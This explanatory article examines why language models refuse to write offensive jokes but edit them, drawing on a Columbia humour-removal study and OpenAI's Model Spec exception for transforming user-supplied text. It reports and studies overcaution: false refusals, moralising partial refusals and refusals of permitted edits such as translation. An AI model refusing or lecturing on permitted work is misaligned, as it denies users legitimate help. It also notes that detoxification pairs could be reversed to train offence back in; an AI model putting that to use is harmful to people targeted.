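# Why language models that refuse to write offensive jokes will still edit them

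## Generation, editing and refusal

Some chat models decline to write a joke on a sensitive subject but will edit a joke on the same subject that the user pastes in. In *Getting Serious about Humor*, Horvitz, Chen and colleagues (2024) reported this behaviour in OpenAI's GPT-4, which they were using to remove the humour from existing jokes.

In a generation request, the user asks for new text, while in an editing request, the user supplies text and asks the model to change it. OpenAI calls such a change a transformation. Both requests can produce an offensive joke, so it seems odd at first that a model treats them differently.

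### How a chat model comes to refuse

A language model produces text a small piece at a time, each piece a likely continuation of what came before. It learns to do this from a very large body of writing, in a first stage of training that does not aim at refusals. Developers add refusals afterwards, usually in two steps. First they train the model on example requests paired with the answers they want, until it produces similar answers. Then they let it answer more requests, have people or another model score the results, and adjust it so that high-scoring kinds of answer become more likely. The model also learns how to refuse from the examples. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) sampled 256 examples from a public safety-training dataset and found that most of the refusals among them decline first and then give a reason.

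According to *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI used to train its models to answer safe requests in full and refuse unsafe ones. For GPT-5, the company switched to judging the answer instead of the request. The reward is the product *h* × *s*, where *h* measures how much the answer helps the user and *s* measures how well it keeps to policy. Both scores run from 0 to 1, and *s* is 0 for a severe breach. A very funny joke that plainly breaks the policy therefore gets no reward. A bare refusal gets little because it is safe but unhelpful, while a refusal that includes a usable alternative can get a good deal more. The change affects editing fairly directly, because a good answer to a request to clean up an insult leaves out the insult that the request contains.

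Providers can also run filters, which are separate programs that score a text and block it if the score is too high. Google's *Safety settings*, a guide for developers using its Gemini models, describes filters that act on both the user's request and the model's answer. When a filter blocks something, the developer's software receives an error code and no text. Google leaves the adjustable filters off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models, but some protections, such as those for child safety, always stay on. A companion document, *Safety and content filters*, describes the filters as a barrier and adds that they "don't directly influence the model's behavior".

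Filters seem to account for only a small share of the refusals that users meet, at least when the requests are plainly harmful. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models. Filters blocked 2% of the requests, whereas in 77% of cases the model itself replied without doing the task. (The team had removed harmless rewriting requests from its set beforehand, so these figures are of little use for predicting how models treat edits.)

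Written rules are a third factor, distinct from training and filters. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how the company wants its models to behave, covers user-supplied text at length. But OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) cautions that production models do not yet fully match the document. Training may lag behind a new rule, and a model can give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then go wrong on an unfamiliar case. The rule is therefore good evidence of what OpenAI intends, but testing is needed to establish what its models do.

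### Offensive, hateful and toxic text

Researchers have not settled on one set of terms, and the choice of term matters because rules depend on it. "Offensive" is broad. The definition from OLID, a widely used collection of labelled social media posts, covers profanity, threats and insults, whether veiled or direct; *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (2026) reprints it. "Hate speech" is narrower, and one dataset definition collected in *SMARTER* (2025) describes it as language that attacks, demeans, threatens or insults a group because of race, religion, disability, gender or a similar trait. Hate speech is therefore a type of offensive language, and the review *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (2021) also classifies it that way. The review adds that a personal attack, by contrast, may have nothing to do with the target's identity.

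"Toxic" is looser than either. *Mitigating Biases to Embrace Diversity* (2024) uses it for any harm-inflicting expression, including hate speech. *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025) uses it to cover hate speech, abusive language and sexual harassment, and notes that toxic language may be aggressive swearing aimed at no social group. "Toxicity" is also a common name for what automatic classifiers measure, as in "toxicity score".

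A joke can easily be offensive without being hateful. Suppose a user has this one, complete with a grammatical slip:

> Accountants is so dull that their houseplants ask for a transfer.

The joke mildly insults people, so it is offensive on a broad definition, but it is not hateful because it does not attack anyone's race, religion or other protected trait. OpenAI makes a similar distinction. Neither users nor developers can override its ban on hateful content about protected groups, but a user can set aside its default rule against gratuitous abuse by asking. The *Model Spec* gives the example of a short, balding computer science professor who wants the model to roast them. The model should oblige, and the document marks a refusal as a violation. By the same reasoning, the model should presumably write a joke about dull accountants when asked.

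Providers' labels are less stable than these distinctions suggest. An older version of Google's guide defined hate speech as content that is "rude, disrespectful, or profane", which arguably covers the accountant joke. The current guide limits the term to content that promotes violence or incites hatred against people on the basis of certain attributes, and the joke clearly does neither. Statistics about "hate speech" are therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition they are based on.

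### The three directions of an edit

A user could make at least five requests on the topic of this joke.

| Request | Kind of request | Effect on the offence |
|---|---|---|
| Write a new joke about dull accountants | Generation | No earlier text to compare with |
| Translate this joke | Editing | Leaves it as it was |
| Correct its grammar | Editing | Leaves it as it was |
| Remove the offence | Editing | Removes it |
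| Make it harsher | Editing | Adds to it |

The last column gives the direction of an edit, meaning whether it removes offence, leaves it unchanged or adds to it. Reporting that a model "will still edit" a joke without giving the direction leaves out most of what a reader would want to know.

A model that has refused to write an offensive joke may then be asked to edit the user's copy of it. If the model removes the offence, the user gets a harmless sentence, and it is hard to see what a refusal would have protected. Horvitz and colleagues described this case. If the model translates the joke, the result is about as rude as the original, so the model has produced the sort of text it declined to write. OpenAI's transformation exception is meant for cases like this, and says that its models should carry out certain edits of user-supplied text even where they could not generate the result. If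 the model makes the joke harsher, it adds rudeness of its own. That request is an edit in form but close to generation in substance, and the exception does not cover adding new disallowed content.

The verb in a request does not always reliably indicate the direction. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, treat translation of sensitive text as a legitimate task, so a refusal to translate counts as the model's error. They leave rephrasing off their list of benign tasks because a request to rephrase can be harmful, for instance when the user wants a call for violence to sound more persuasive. "Rephrase this" could go in any of the three directions. Even a grammar correction leaves the offence only roughly unchanged, since a fluent insult may offend more than a clumsy one.

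Removal is further complicated because humour and offence are separate properties of a text. An editor could turn the example into "Accountants' offices are so quiet that the houseplants ask for a transfer", which is still a joke but no longer insults anybody. The editor could instead delete six words and leave "Accountants ask for a transfer", a sentence that might appear in a newspaper. Editing a joke slightly so that it becomes a serious text, as in the second edit, is called unfunning, and here it also removes the insult as a side effect.

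The first edit is closer to detoxification, which means rewriting abusive text to remove the abuse while keeping the meaning. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (Im, Yuan and Färber, 2026) studies refusals of this task. Keeping all of the meaning is more an aim than a description of what happens. The original joke partly meant that accountants are dull, and the polite version drops this.

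### Paired texts

If someone keeps the original text next to the edited one, the two make a pair, and a large collection of such pairs is a parallel dataset. The texts in each pair should differ in one property and otherwise stay as alike as possible. Horvitz and colleagues give a harmless example from an online game in which players turned satirical headlines into serious ones:

- "Scientists Discover Delicious New Species"
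- "Scientists Discover New Species"

A single word makes the headline funny. Both headlines in a pair like this have the same subject, so a program trained on such pairs to tell funny headlines from serious ones cannot rely on subject matter and has to learn from what the edit changed.

The datasets that matter most for the safety question contain pairs of texts that differ in offensiveness. The accountant joke and its polite version would make one very mild entry. Either text in a pair can serve as the input, so someone could take pairs made by removing offence and train a model to put it back. Horvitz and colleagues warned about this misuse.

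### Full, partial and false refusals

A full refusal is a reply that declines the task, with or without the words "I can't". *XSTest* (2023), a set of test questions for finding needless refusals, counts replies that only propose something else as full refusals, such as suggesting decorating a piñata when the user asked about smashing one. Li and colleagues likewise classify a reply by whether it delivers what the user asked for, regardless of any stated refusal or agreement, since replies sometimes include a refusal but still complete the task, or agree to the task but don't complete it.

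Refusals by recent models look different from those of 2024 and are harder to identify. Li and colleagues found apologies in more than 90% of refusals by OpenAI and Anthropic models released in early 2024. By early 2026 the rate was between 0% and 4%, so a researcher who counted refusals by searching for "sorry" would now miss nearly all of them. Across the 16 models, 39% of refusals came with a substantive alternative. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the company made this style official in September 2025 by changing the refusal style in its *Model Spec* to safe completion. A user who asks for a cutting joke about accountants might therefore get a gentle one about spreadsheets, and two careful graders could disagree about whether the model had refused.

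A partial refusal does the task but adds moralising or warnings. For example, the model translates the accountant joke and then adds a paragraph on respect for other people's work. Im and colleagues use the term in this sense and include partial refusals in their refusal rates, which can make those rates higher than if they counted only outright refusals. *XSTest*, by contrast, applies the term to any mixture of refusal and compliance. Li and colleagues have a category of partial compliance for replies that deliver a recognisable part of the task and leave the rest undone. This category would probably include an example in the *Model Spec* in which a user wants an advertisement for a flatmate that excludes white people, and the model writes the advertisement without the exclusion.

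A false refusal, which some authors call over-refusal, is a refusal of a request that is acceptable under the rules being applied. Im and colleagues define it by separating whether the text is toxic from whether the task is admissible. When a user asks a model to detoxify a hateful post, the task is admissible, so a refusal is false however vile the post is. If the user asks the model to endorse the post, the task is inadmissible and a refusal is correct.

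Answering the second question does require a rule, and rules differ between providers and products. Under OpenAI's published rules, refusing to translate the accountant joke would be a false refusal, and presumably so would refusing to write a new one. A school that instructed its chatbot never to mock anyone would consider it correct to refuse to write the new joke.

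## A Columbia experiment in removing humour from jokes

While looking for a way to produce training data for programs that detect humour, Horvitz and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 would edit jokes of a kind it declined to write. The most useful data are pairs like the two headlines about a new species, which are scarce because people have had to write them by hand. The team, six researchers at Columbia University and one at EPFL in Switzerland, tested whether language models could write them instead. Their paper appeared in August 2024 at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics and won an Outstanding Paper Award. Nearly all of it is about how well models remove humour, with one sentence on the refusals in the ethics statement.

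### The Unfun game

The new-species pair comes from an online game, and the team used the game's collected headlines as its benchmark. West and Horvitz (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Satire, or "Paper on Computational Humor Accepted Despite Making Serious Advances"*, had built the game to find out which words make a satirical headline funny. (This is Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research; the first author of the Columbia paper is Zachary Horvitz. Robert West worked on both.)

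In the game, Unfun.me, members of the public took the joke out of headlines that professionals had already written. This is much easier than turning serious headlines into funny ones, which few people have the talent to do. Even at *The Onion*, the American satirical newspaper, only 16 of the 600 headlines that writers come up with each week make it into print.

A player gets an *Onion* headline and tries to make it pass for real news by changing as few words as possible. "BP ready to resume oil spilling", for example, becomes serious when the last word changes to "drilling". Other players then estimate, from 0% to 100%, how likely it is that the edited headline came from a serious outlet. The editor's reward is

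√(*r* × *s*)

where *r* is the average of those estimates and *s* is the similarity of the two headlines, which falls from 1 towards 0 as the player changes more words. Because the formula multiplies the two, a player earns nothing for an untouched joke that nobody believes, and nothing for a believable headline that shares no words with the original. The raters also judge an unedited headline whose source the game has on file, and they earn points only for that one. They cannot tell which headline is which, so their best strategy is to be honest about both.

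Players were only moderately good at this. By the time of the 2019 paper, they had produced 2,801 edits of 1,191 headlines, and a third of the edits changed a single word. Among the 1,806 edits with at least two ratings, a majority of raters judged 36% serious and 32% satirical, and raters split evenly on the rest. These volunteers are the "human players" in the Columbia experiment, and they set a lower bar than professional editors would. The Columbia team used a copy of the collection from February 2023, by which time it had grown to 11,831 edits.

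### How the team compared models with players

Horvitz and colleagues gave the players' task to four language models: GPT-4, its predecessor GPT-3.5, and two versions of Mistral 7B, a much smaller model. Each request contained a short description of the task and eight example headlines, each shown before and after an edit that players had rated highly. The model then had to edit a new headline in the same way.

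The team also wrote a much simpler program, RoBERTa-swap, which takes no instructions. It finds the word in a headline that is most surprising compared with the word a small language model would predict in its place, then substitutes the predicted word. It does this three times.

The team then reversed the task, giving the models the serious version of a headline and asking them to make it funny, again with examples. Even the joke-writing half of the experiment consisted of editing requests, because the models always had a headline to start from.

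To judge the results, the team trained humour classifiers, programs that label a headline as funny or serious, on different sets of headlines. One was trained on *Onion* headlines and GPT-4's serious versions of them, and another on the players' serious versions and GPT-4's jokes. The team tested every classifier on the same 750 headlines. Half were genuine satire and half were player edits that had scored well in the game, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. If a model's headlines are convincing substitutes for the human ones, a classifier trained on them should do nearly as well as one trained on the human ones.

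Separately, ten American university students rated 100 headlines from each source. Three students saw each headline and decided whether it looked like real news, satire or neither. Those who chose satire also scored how funny it was. Each headline's rating was the majority view.

| Direction | Source of the headlines | Accuracy of the Mistral classifier | Taken for real news | At least slightly funny | Funny |
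|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing humour | Unfun players | 80.3% | 33% | 21% | 7% |
| Removing humour | GPT-4 | 76.5% | 49% | 21% | 3% |
| Removing humour | GPT-3.5 | 72.9% | 51% | 23% | 3% |
| Removing humour | RoBERTa-swap | 69.9% | 30% | 15% | 5% |
| No editing | Unrelated real news | 66.3% | 81% | 2% | 0% |
| Adding humour | GPT-4 | 69.5% | 10% | 45% | 10% |
| Adding humour | GPT-3.5 | 69.9% | 11% | 54% | 8% |
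| No editing | *The Onion* | – | 4% | 68% | 24% |

GPT-4's serious headlines were nearly as useful for training as the players' (76.5% against 80.3%), but its jokes were much less useful (69.5%). RoBERTa-swap, the crudest way of removing humour, scored 69.9%, so its training data was about as good as GPT-4's jokes. A second classifier, built on RoBERTa, produced the same ordering: 72.7% with the players' serious headlines, 69.9% with GPT-4's serious headlines and 59.7% with GPT-4's jokes.

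The students rated GPT-4's edits more favourably than the classifier did. They took 49% of its edited headlines for real news, against 33% of the players'. They accepted only 81% of headlines that had come from news sites, so 49% is better than it looks. GPT-4 did poorly at adding humour. The students found 10% of its satirical headlines funny, against 24% of *The Onion*'s, and the team found no significant improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

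Students preferred GPT-4's edits, but classifiers did better when trained on the players' edits. One likely reason for the difference is that the serious half of the test consisted of player edits, which favoured classifiers trained on them. Another is that GPT-4 changed more words than it needed to, 3.8 per headline against the players' 2.9, and tended to move the wording towards newspaper style. *The Onion* had a headline about the singer Tom Petty planning to play "some new stuff he's been working on" at the Super Bowl. A player moved the concert to Coachella, a music festival where new songs would be normal. GPT-4 left Petty at the Super Bowl and had him "perform new material", which arguably leaves the joke in place but sounds enough like a news agency that a student could easily take it for real news.

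The funniness figures are rough. The team measured agreement between raters with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It was 0.51 for whether a headline looked real and only 0.21 for whether it was outright funny. The gap between GPT-4 and *The Onion* is still statistically significant, but a gap of two or three points between models is weak evidence of a real difference.

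### English-Hindi tweets

The Unfun collection is on the internet, so the models might have memorised some of it. The team checked 200 headlines and found that 7 of GPT-4's serious versions, and none of its jokes, matched existing ones. Most of the matches across all the models were simple edits that anyone might think of. As a further check, the team used a collection of tweets that mix English and Hindi, for which no pairs existed. The researchers had no human examples to show GPT-4, so they had it edit 50 tweets without any and picked nine good results to use as examples from then on.

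Three bilingual annotators rated 125 tweets of each kind. They found 16% of GPT-4's edited tweets humorous, about the same as for tweets that were never meant to be funny (16.8%). But they found only 48% of the original jokes humorous, so some of GPT-4's successes were tweets they would not have found funny before the edit. The edits were heavier than for headlines, at 6.6 words per tweet.

The team then asked GPT-4 whether each edited tweet was still funny and threw out those it labelled as humorous. That left 56 of the 125, and the annotators found two of them (3.6%) humorous. Judging by the percentages, the annotators saw humour in about 18 of the 69 rejected tweets, so GPT-4 discarded around 50 edits that had worked. It seems to have been better at removing humour than at judging whether any remained.

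The edited tweets also exposed a weakness in existing classifiers. A classifier trained only on the original collection correctly labelled just 18.6% of 97 successfully edited tweets, far worse than guessing. It had presumably learned to associate certain slang and hashtags with jokes, and the edits left many of these in place. When the team replaced half of the non-humorous training tweets with GPT-4's edits, accuracy rose to 66% on edited tweets but fell from 69.5% to 66.3% on the original collection.

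### Why removing humour is easier than adding it

Horvitz and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from how language models learn and write. Training pushes a model towards likely words, but a joke often depends on an unlikely one, such as "spilling" where a reader expects "drilling". Such a model will tend to replace the odd word with the expected one, which removes the joke. To write a joke, it has to choose an unlikely word that also works, and they doubt that this kind of training provides the "creative spark" for that.

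RoBERTa-swap offers some support for this, because it only replaces unlikely words with likely ones. The students took 30% of its headlines for real news, close to the 33% for the players' headlines. Its edits were clumsier, though. It changed an *Onion* headline about President Obama taking a surprise caller during his weekly radio address to "Panama takes in migrants during weekly radio address".

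Another, simpler reason is probably that an unlikely word is not enough to make a joke, whoever writes it. West and Horvitz examined 254 edits that had replaced a single phrase and found that nearly all of the funny versions relied on what they call false analogy. Such a headline takes two things that share some property but differ on a scale that people care about, such as status, and treats one as if it were the other. Their example is "2018 Pepsi vintage benefits from outstanding high-fructose corn harvest". It treats Pepsi like Bordeaux wine, which is also a popular drink but, unlike Pepsi, has vintages.

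The writer of that headline has to think of the second drink, check that the two drinks are alike and unlike in the right ways, and phrase the result like a newspaper. An editor can ruin the joke just by putting the wine back. Far more words would make a given headline serious than would make it funny, so removing humour should be easier than adding it, for both people and machines. The success rate at *The Onion* suggests that it is. On this view, the way models learn may help explain why GPT-4 fell short of professional satirists, but it is not needed to explain why removing humour is easier. The Columbia team offered its account as a hypothesis and ran no experiment to distinguish between the two explanations.

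GPT-4's failed jokes usually had roughly the right structure. Given a serious headline about a racing driver whose car had broken the rules, it wrote that inspectors had discovered the car was a spaceship. In *The Onion*'s original, the car was an airplane. It is hard to say exactly why the airplane is better, which may be part of why the task is difficult.

### Joke writing by other and newer models

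The claim that language models struggle to write jokes was open to dispute even in 2024. Gorenz and Schwarz (2024), in *How funny is ChatGPT?*, showed ChatGPT 3.5 fifty local-news headlines from *The Onion* and asked for twenty new ones in the same style. They mixed the new headlines with real ones from *The Onion*, and 217 students rated them from 0 to 6 without knowing the source. ChatGPT averaged 2.37 and *The Onion* 2.49, a difference that was not statistically significant. However, 48.8% of the students preferred *The Onion*'s headlines on average, while 36.9% preferred ChatGPT's.

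This result is compatible with GPT-3.5's poor performance in the Columbia experiment because the tasks were different. ChatGPT could choose any subject for its twenty headlines and drop those that didn't produce a good joke. The Columbia models had to find a joke in a particular headline, which may not always have contained a good one. Gorenz and Schwarz also note that requests with examples and constraints tend to get better jokes. They think vague requests explain an earlier, widely cited finding that ChatGPT kept repeating a few weak jokes.

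More recent models do better, or at least need less help. Castro, Chiruzzo and colleagues (2026) organised *SemEval-2026 Task 1*, the first shared competition in general joke writing by computer, with 37 teams. The jokes had to include rare pairs of words or relate to recent headlines, which made it hard to reuse old jokes. According to the competition's results page, MWAHAHA, members of the public and paid annotators compared two systems at a time and picked the funnier. The organisers entered Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with simple instructions as a baseline, and it tied for first place in every part of the competition. Most of the elaborate systems did not beat it by more than the statistical error. No comedians took part, so the ranking does not show how far the best systems are from *The Onion*.

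Tikhonov and Ivanov (2026), in *lmfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1*, describe the system that came first in English. It used Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 to write 50 candidate jokes for each task and selected one. They argue that models can now write plenty of plausible jokes and that the hard part is picking the one an audience will like. When they asked a language model which of two jokes was better, its answer matched human choices only 32% to 41% of the time on three datasets, which is worse than chance. A selection program that learned from human choices reached 64% to 83%. This fits with GPT-4's poor judgement of its own edited tweets two years earlier. However, the plain Gemini baseline tied with their system, so careful selection seems to have helped little in the contest itself.

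Those figures are a reason for caution about two other rankings, which also rely on models as judges. *HumorGen* (2026) used a version of Meta's Llama as the judge and ranked GPT-5, Kimi-K2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro highest of 15 models on headline jokes. *HumorRank* (2026) gave its judges a theory of humour to apply instead of just asking them the question. Two judge models produced very similar rankings, and on difficult pairs they agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other.

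Tony Veale, who studies computational humour at University College Dublin, is less impressed, and in *The Parallax View* describes language models' jokes as well formed but lacking "bite". In Veale's earlier work, a human judge found only 19.3% of a model's jokes both new and moderately funny, and a further 11.3% were old jokes that the model had reproduced or slightly reworked. Models also have trouble explaining jokes. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (Loakman, Thorne and Lin, 2025) tested eight models on 600 jokes, from puns to topical humour, and none could reliably explain every type.

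On balance, the Columbia paper's statement that models "struggle to generate humor" is out of date. By 2025, leading models could write short jokes that ordinary readers enjoyed, even if they seldom matched a professional's best. But none of these later studies asked the same model both to add and to remove humour, so they cannot show whether models are still better at removing it.

### The remark about refusals

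In the warning about misuse in their ethics statement, Horvitz and colleagues report "numerous settings" in which GPT-4 refused to generate jokes on offensive topics. They add that it "had no trouble editing texts to remove humor and offensiveness".

They give no counts, no wording of the requests and no list of topics. "Numerous settings" could mean half a dozen refusals or several hundred. They also do not say whether GPT-3.5 or Mistral did the same. In the main experiments they ran every model with a setting that adds randomness to its answers, so the same request could get a refusal once and a joke the next time. The remark therefore does not show that GPT-4 always, or even usually, refused such topics.

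The word "generate" is also ambiguous. In the rest of the paper, generating humour means making a serious headline funny. If the refusals arose in that part of the work, GPT-4 was refusing to edit text that the user had supplied, and the contrast was between adding humour and removing it. People usually take the paper to show a contrast between writing and editing, but that would be right only if the researchers had asked for jokes from scratch. The ethics statement is compatible with both readings.

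According to the remark, GPT-4 agreed to edit offensive jokes by removing the humour. The remark does not cover translating an offensive joke, correcting its grammar or making it crueller, so it is no evidence that GPT-4 would have agreed to do those things.

The raters scored headlines for realism, humour, grammar and coherence, but not for offensiveness, so the team also did not measure how well GPT-4 removed offence. The headlines were not especially offensive. In the single-phrase edits that West and Horvitz analysed, 68% of the jokes relied on a contrast between high and low status and only 7% on obscenity. Still, GPT-4 must have handled some rude material, because the annotators received a warning about upsetting content and the tweet collection includes swearing.

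The format of the requests may account for part of the contrast. In the published experiments, each prompt included eight or nine completed edits before the one the model had to do, and models tend to continue a pattern like that. A request for a joke about a sensitive subject, with no examples, provides no such pattern. A fair comparison would use the same topics and number of examples for writing and for editing, repeat each request many times, and count the refusals.

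The remark is still credible as a first-hand report. The researchers had worked closely with GPT-4 on thousands of jokes and had no obvious reason to exaggerate a point that is awkward for their own method. The remark is good evidence that the pattern occurred in GPT-4 at the time, but very weak evidence of how often it did.

### Ability and willingness

The experiment measured how well models perform, while the remark concerns what GPT-4 was willing to do. These are easy to confuse because GPT-4 was both better at removing humour and more willing to do it. But poor ability does not by itself lead to a refusal. For example, when GPT-4 could not produce a good joke about a racing driver's car, it wrote a mediocre one.

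A refusal also does not show that the model lacks the skill, since OpenAI's models have written at least some jokes that make fun of people. Gorenz and Schwarz also had ChatGPT 3.5 compete with members of the public on three comic tasks, one of which was to describe something awful, such as a friend's singing, in a funny and brutally honest way. ChatGPT wrote every insult they asked for and did better at this than at the other two tasks, beating 87% of the human writers. The result surprised them because OpenAI had designed ChatGPT to avoid offensive speech. Veale later used GPT-4.1 to write 2,658 jokes on 100 topics, including Donald Trump, J.K. Rowling and the Great Famine, and selected those that the model predicted would divide an audience.

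Willingness can also affect how able a model appears to be. Veale argues that training models to be polite can make their jokes bland. A model trained this way might write a harmless version of a joke instead of a cutting one, and a rater would mark it down as unfunny without knowing that caution was the cause. This could explain some of the gap between GPT-4 and *The Onion*. The Columbia data include a relevant comparison between Mistral 7B and the version its developer trained to follow instructions. Classifiers trained on their jokes scored almost the same, at 66.3% and 65.2%. However, training a model to follow instructions is not the same as training it to avoid offence, so the comparison is only weak evidence.

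In early 2024, GPT-4 often refused to write offensive jokes, according to the team, and its jokes were not very good. Newer models write better jokes. How often they refuse to write offensive ones depends on what developers train them to decline, and a joke-writing contest does not measure that.

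## OpenAI's exception for text the user supplies

In May 2024 OpenAI released the first draft of its *Model Spec*, which set out what its models should decline to write, with an exception for text that the user supplies. OpenAI has since narrowed that exception.

### From "never refuse" to "limited requests"

The May 2024 draft listed several rules that users and developers could not override. Among other things, models had to obey the law, withhold instructions for creating chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats, and respect people's privacy. They also had to avoid content unsuitable for a professional setting, which for OpenAI included erotica, extreme gore, slurs and unsolicited profanity. OpenAI put an exception directly after this list. "Notwithstanding the rules stated above", a model "should never refuse the task of transforming or analyzing content" that the user had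 supplied.

OpenAI gave translating, paraphrasing, analysing, summarising and classifying as examples of what the exception covered, and attached two conditions. The model could not add "significant, new information", and the user had to supply the text itself, in a message or an uploaded file, rather than a link or the title of a book.

Read literally, this permission was very broad. The rules above it included those on weapons and on obeying the law, so a model that followed the wording would have had to paraphrase even a weapons manual, which OpenAI probably did not intend. Under a separate default in the same draft, models were to change only the parts of a text that the user asked them to change. A model translating the accountant joke into French would therefore have to keep the insult, although in a chat it could point out that a change seemed warranted.

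In its February version, OpenAI (2025) replaced "never refuse" with an instruction to comply with "limited requests". It added encoding, formatting and improving grammar to the list of permitted edits, but set a stricter limit on new content. The 2024 draft had allowed new information that was not significant. Under the 2025 version, a model should "only output material drawn from the user's own input", without adding disallowed content or refining dangerous details. OpenAI also named one kind of content that a model may not produce even by transforming the user's text, which is sexual content involving minors.

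The phrase "drawn from the user's own input" has to refer to meaning, because a German translation of an English joke may share no words with it. The test is therefore fairly easy to apply to a translation but harder to apply to a paraphrase, where the model has more freedom over emphasis and tone.

OpenAI did not change the wording in April (OpenAI, 2025) or in the version of 27 October 2025. By then the exception had the authority level "root", which means that users, developers and even OpenAI's own system messages cannot override it. Read literally, this would let the school in the earlier example stop its chatbot from writing a rude joke about accountants but not from translating one. OpenAI presumably did not intend this either, since it promises developers broad latitude to restrict what their products do.

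OpenAI later revised the Model Spec several times. *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduced principles for users aged 13 to 17 in December 2025. An update in August 2026 added more on teenagers and on how models should handle false premises. OpenAI mentions no change to the transformation rule in its release notes for these two updates, though both updates included small edits that it does not list.

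The newest version of the Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI announced that it had reorganised the document around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and minimising harm. It also dropped most of its rules on style and began to call the model "GPT" instead of "the assistant" (Constantin, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, 2026). In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the blogger Mowshowitz compared the new text with the old and judged them similar in philosophy and practice, with the same red lines and essentially the same order of authority. The transformation exception has therefore probably survived. But Mowshowitz also counted many line edits, and one of them could have changed a clause that matters for offensive text, so what follows describes the exception as worded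 in October 2025 and only probably applies to the new version.

### OpenAI's reasons

OpenAI's main argument is that a user who already has a text gains little from a transformed copy of it, so the "incremental risk for harm in transforming it is minimal". The argument concerns marginal risk, meaning how much more harm the user could do with the output than without it, rather than how unpleasant the output is. Someone who wants the spelling corrected in a bigoted joke could have posted the misspelt version anyway. One strength of the argument is that it does not depend on the user's good intentions, which a model can rarely check.

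OpenAI adds that other tools can do much of this work, such as encoding, formatting, spell-checking and translation, without advanced AI. A user whom the model turned away could use a translation website instead. People also have many legitimate reasons to transform sensitive text, and OpenAI gives content moderation and annotation as examples. A moderator judging a post in a language they don't read needs an accurate translation, because one that left out the insults could lead them to approve the post.

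These reasons fit spell-checking very well, but they fit paraphrasing, which OpenAI also permits, less well. A simple tool paraphrases badly, but a capable model can improve the text as it paraphrases, which is why Maskey and colleagues left rephrasing off their list of benign tasks. OpenAI's safeguard is the ban on refining dangerous details, which makes sense for a bomb recipe but is hard to apply to a joke. If a model paraphrases a hateful joke and improves the timing, more people may repeat it, even though the model has added no new claim about the group and refined nothing that one would normally call a dangerous detail.

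OpenAI illustrates the rule with two examples, neither of which involves offensive text. In one, a user wants to know how to ask in German whether weed is legal and where to get it. In the other, a user uploads an alumni directory and wants a spreadsheet of names, class years and phone numbers. OpenAI marks a refusal as a violation in both cases. The directory example shows that "minimal" risk can be more than zero, since a spreadsheet of phone numbers makes nuisance calls somewhat easier than a PDF does.

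### What the exception leaves out

A model may not create or infer missing parts of disallowed content. A user who pastes the first half of a racist joke and asks for the punchline is asking the model to generate content, even though the user supplied part of the joke. The same presumably applies when a user asks the model to restore a slur that a website has replaced with asterisks in a post.

The user must also include the text directly. OpenAI does not let a model use a link, a reference or a title to fetch disallowed content and then transform it. This limit follows from the marginal-risk argument, because someone who supplies only the title of a collection of racist jokes may not have the jokes.

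A good cause does not extend the exception to new material. A researcher building a hate speech detector can ask the model to classify or translate posts they already have, if the exception covers hateful posts at all, but cannot ask it to write more, however useful they would be. The exception also applies only to information, not actions, so a model should not do something forbidden merely because the user calls it a "translation" of their text.

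OpenAI treats disallowed content "in another language", written backwards or in cipher as equivalent to the plain version. A request for a new hateful joke in Finnish is therefore the same as a request for one in English. By the same logic, a model that translates a user's hateful joke into Finnish has produced a hateful joke, so the translation is allowed only under an exception.

### Whether hateful content is "sensitive content"

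The transformation exception overrides only OpenAI's policies on restricted and sensitive content. Whether a model may translate a hateful joke depends on whether the joke falls into one of those categories, which is not entirely clear from OpenAI's text.

Restricted content includes dangerous instructions and private personal data. A model may transform this content but may not generate it for any purpose, including educational and historical ones. A model may also transform sensitive content, "such as erotica or gore", and may generate it in suitable contexts, such as educational or medical ones. The ban on hateful content covers slurs, insults and any language that demeans or dehumanises a protected group.

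The order of the document suggests that hateful content counts as sensitive content. The ban on hateful content comes after the heading on sensitive content and before the transformation exception, among rules on erotica, gore and violent extremism. The words "such as" indicate that erotica and gore are only examples. Similarly, OpenAI's heading on restricted content names two kinds of material, but the rules after it also cover political manipulation and creators' rights.

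OpenAI's ban on hateful content still allows a model to depict such content in critical, analytical or educational contexts, as long as the model does not endorse it. This exception also matches the definition of sensitive content and conflicts with the definition of restricted content.

There are two reasons to doubt this, however. The ban has its own list of acceptable contexts, which doesn't include transformations. The order of the document is also an imperfect guide, because the rule against personal abuse comes between the ban on hateful content and the exception. If position alone decided what counts as sensitive content, a roast of a balding professor would count too, which makes little sense when anyone can get one by asking.

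In one example in the October 2025 text, a user asks to see a piece of extremist propaganda against an ethnic group, with an explanation of why it is harmful. OpenAI approves an answer that quotes a line, labels it as propaganda and explains the harm, and rejects one that quotes the same line with no criticism. OpenAI evidently does not think that a hateful sentence is acceptable to repeat just because it already exists. But the model found this sentence itself, while the exception is for sentences that the user provides, so the example doesn't settle how the exception applies.

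OpenAI probably regards hateful content as sensitive and would let a model translate it. Under the May 2024 draft, a model could clearly translate a slur, because the exception expressly set aside the rule that covered slurs and OpenAI's broader guidance against hate was only a default. By February 2025, OpenAI had made that guidance a hard rule and narrowed the exception, so the later versions only probably allow it.

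### The five requests under the rule

The answers to the five requests from the start of this topic depend on the joke, so here they are for the joke about dull accountants and for an imagined joke that demeans a protected group.

| Request | Joke about accountants | Joke demeaning a protected group |
|---|---|---|
| Write a new joke | Allowed | Not allowed |
| Translate the user's joke | Allowed | Unclear, probably allowed |
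| Correct its grammar | Allowed | Unclear, probably allowed |
| Remove the offence | Allowed | Allowed |
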